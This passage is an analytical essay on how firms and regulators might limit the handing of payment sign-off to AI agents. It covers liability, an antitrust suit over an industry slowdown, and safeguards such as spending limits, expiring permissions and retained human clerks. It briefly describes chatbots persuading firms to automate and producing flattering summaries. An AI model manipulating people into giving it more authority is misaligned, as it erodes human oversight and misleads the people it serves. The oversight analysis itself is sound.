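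A rule also needs an enforcer. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that institutions can bind AI systems only if the enforcer is another AI, whose own values then matter, or a constraint inside the AI itself. A regulator that used AI to check thousands of firms' payment records would be delegating too. The paper also argues that institutions can protect people by making conflict cause losses for AI, but only while those losses stay large relative to what the AI can produce. Fines on firms have a similar weakness. A fine of $100,000 deters a firm that would save $20,000 by breaking the rule, but not one that would save $2 million.

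Liability changes the payoffs. Handing over the sign-off costs each firm 3 but can shift 5 of business, so firms do it. If they also had to pay more than 2 for the harm they caused to others, such as suppliers whose bank details leaked, they would be better off keeping the sign-off. But if fraud hurts only the firm itself, the firm already pays the full cost, and liability adds no further incentive. Making vendors liable would encourage them to ship safer defaults, though they would probably charge more. Vendors might also insist on a human signature so that they could blame the signer.

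Firms could instead agree among themselves to keep people in control, but competition law may prevent it. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) describes a suit that four chatbot subscribers filed on 18 September 2026. Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed. The subscribers argue that this was an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). But competition makes that difficult, as senior staff at several AI companies said in a July statement.

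Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations, while Altman said companies needn't wait for one. Officials have been suspicious of such requests. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission chair, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration called the bid for an exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out.

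Antitrust law may be a smaller obstacle than it seems. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The subscribers themselves accept that companies may lobby for regulation or ask for an exemption.

Kitchen-equipment suppliers might find it harder to agree to limit automation. They automate to pay manufacturers sooner, and an agreement among buyers to keep paying slowly looks a lot like an agreement on price. The companies that make their ovens would have good grounds to complain. Asking the government for a common rule would be safer, though it could take years.

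### Safeguards for either cause

Some safeguards help whether a firm is responding to advice or to rivals, so it can adopt them before it knows which applies. The simplest is to limit the agent's authority. The kitchen-equipment firm could let the agent release payments under $1,700, roughly the point below which checking isn't worth the director's time, but require her approval for larger payments, new suppliers and changed bank details. If 400 of the firm's 2,000 monthly invoices need her approval, her checks cost about $8,000 a year instead of $40,000. The firm would also need to limit total payments to each supplier, because a fraudster could split one large invoice into several small ones.

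A limit doesn't remove the causes of growing delegation, so they will keep pushing the firm to raise the limit. A rival's faster payments could lead the firm to raise it to $5,000, and so could a flattering summary. The firm can slow this down by requiring two people to approve any increase, though this would also delay justified increases.

The agent's authority could also expire after six months unless someone renews it. Since the effects of AI persuasion tend to fade over months, a director who agreed to automate after a persuasive conversation might judge the question more calmly at renewal. If nobody acts, the sign-off returns by default.

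Expiry dates could reverse more delegation if they all fell on the same day. Suppose the permissions of all 80 automated bakery suppliers lapse together, after developers have corrected the chatbots. The ten firms that always wanted automation renew, and the five that the chatbots had persuaded don't. If the rest wait to see what their competitors do, they see too few renewals to follow, and only 10 firms remain automated, compared with 75 when the chatbots were corrected but permissions didn't lapse. This fails if each firm assumes that the others will renew. A regulator would probably have to set the date.

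Renewal takes time, and suppliers may go unpaid if someone forgets it. People can also start renewing out of habit, just as Claude Code's users approve nearly all permission requests. The person renewing should therefore see an error count that the agent didn't produce, which means paying someone to check a sample of invoices.

Finally, the firm can keep people who know how to do the work. Without them, it can't restore the sign-off when a rival slows down or a fraud comes to light. Its clerks could process 100 invoices a month by hand, without seeing the agent's answer. At six minutes each and $40 an hour, that would cost $4,800 a year. The firm could mix in a few fake bad invoices to test whether anyone still notices them, as long as it can reliably stop them from being paid. A rival that skips this saves the $4,800, so many firms may keep doing it only if their bank or insurer requires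 it.
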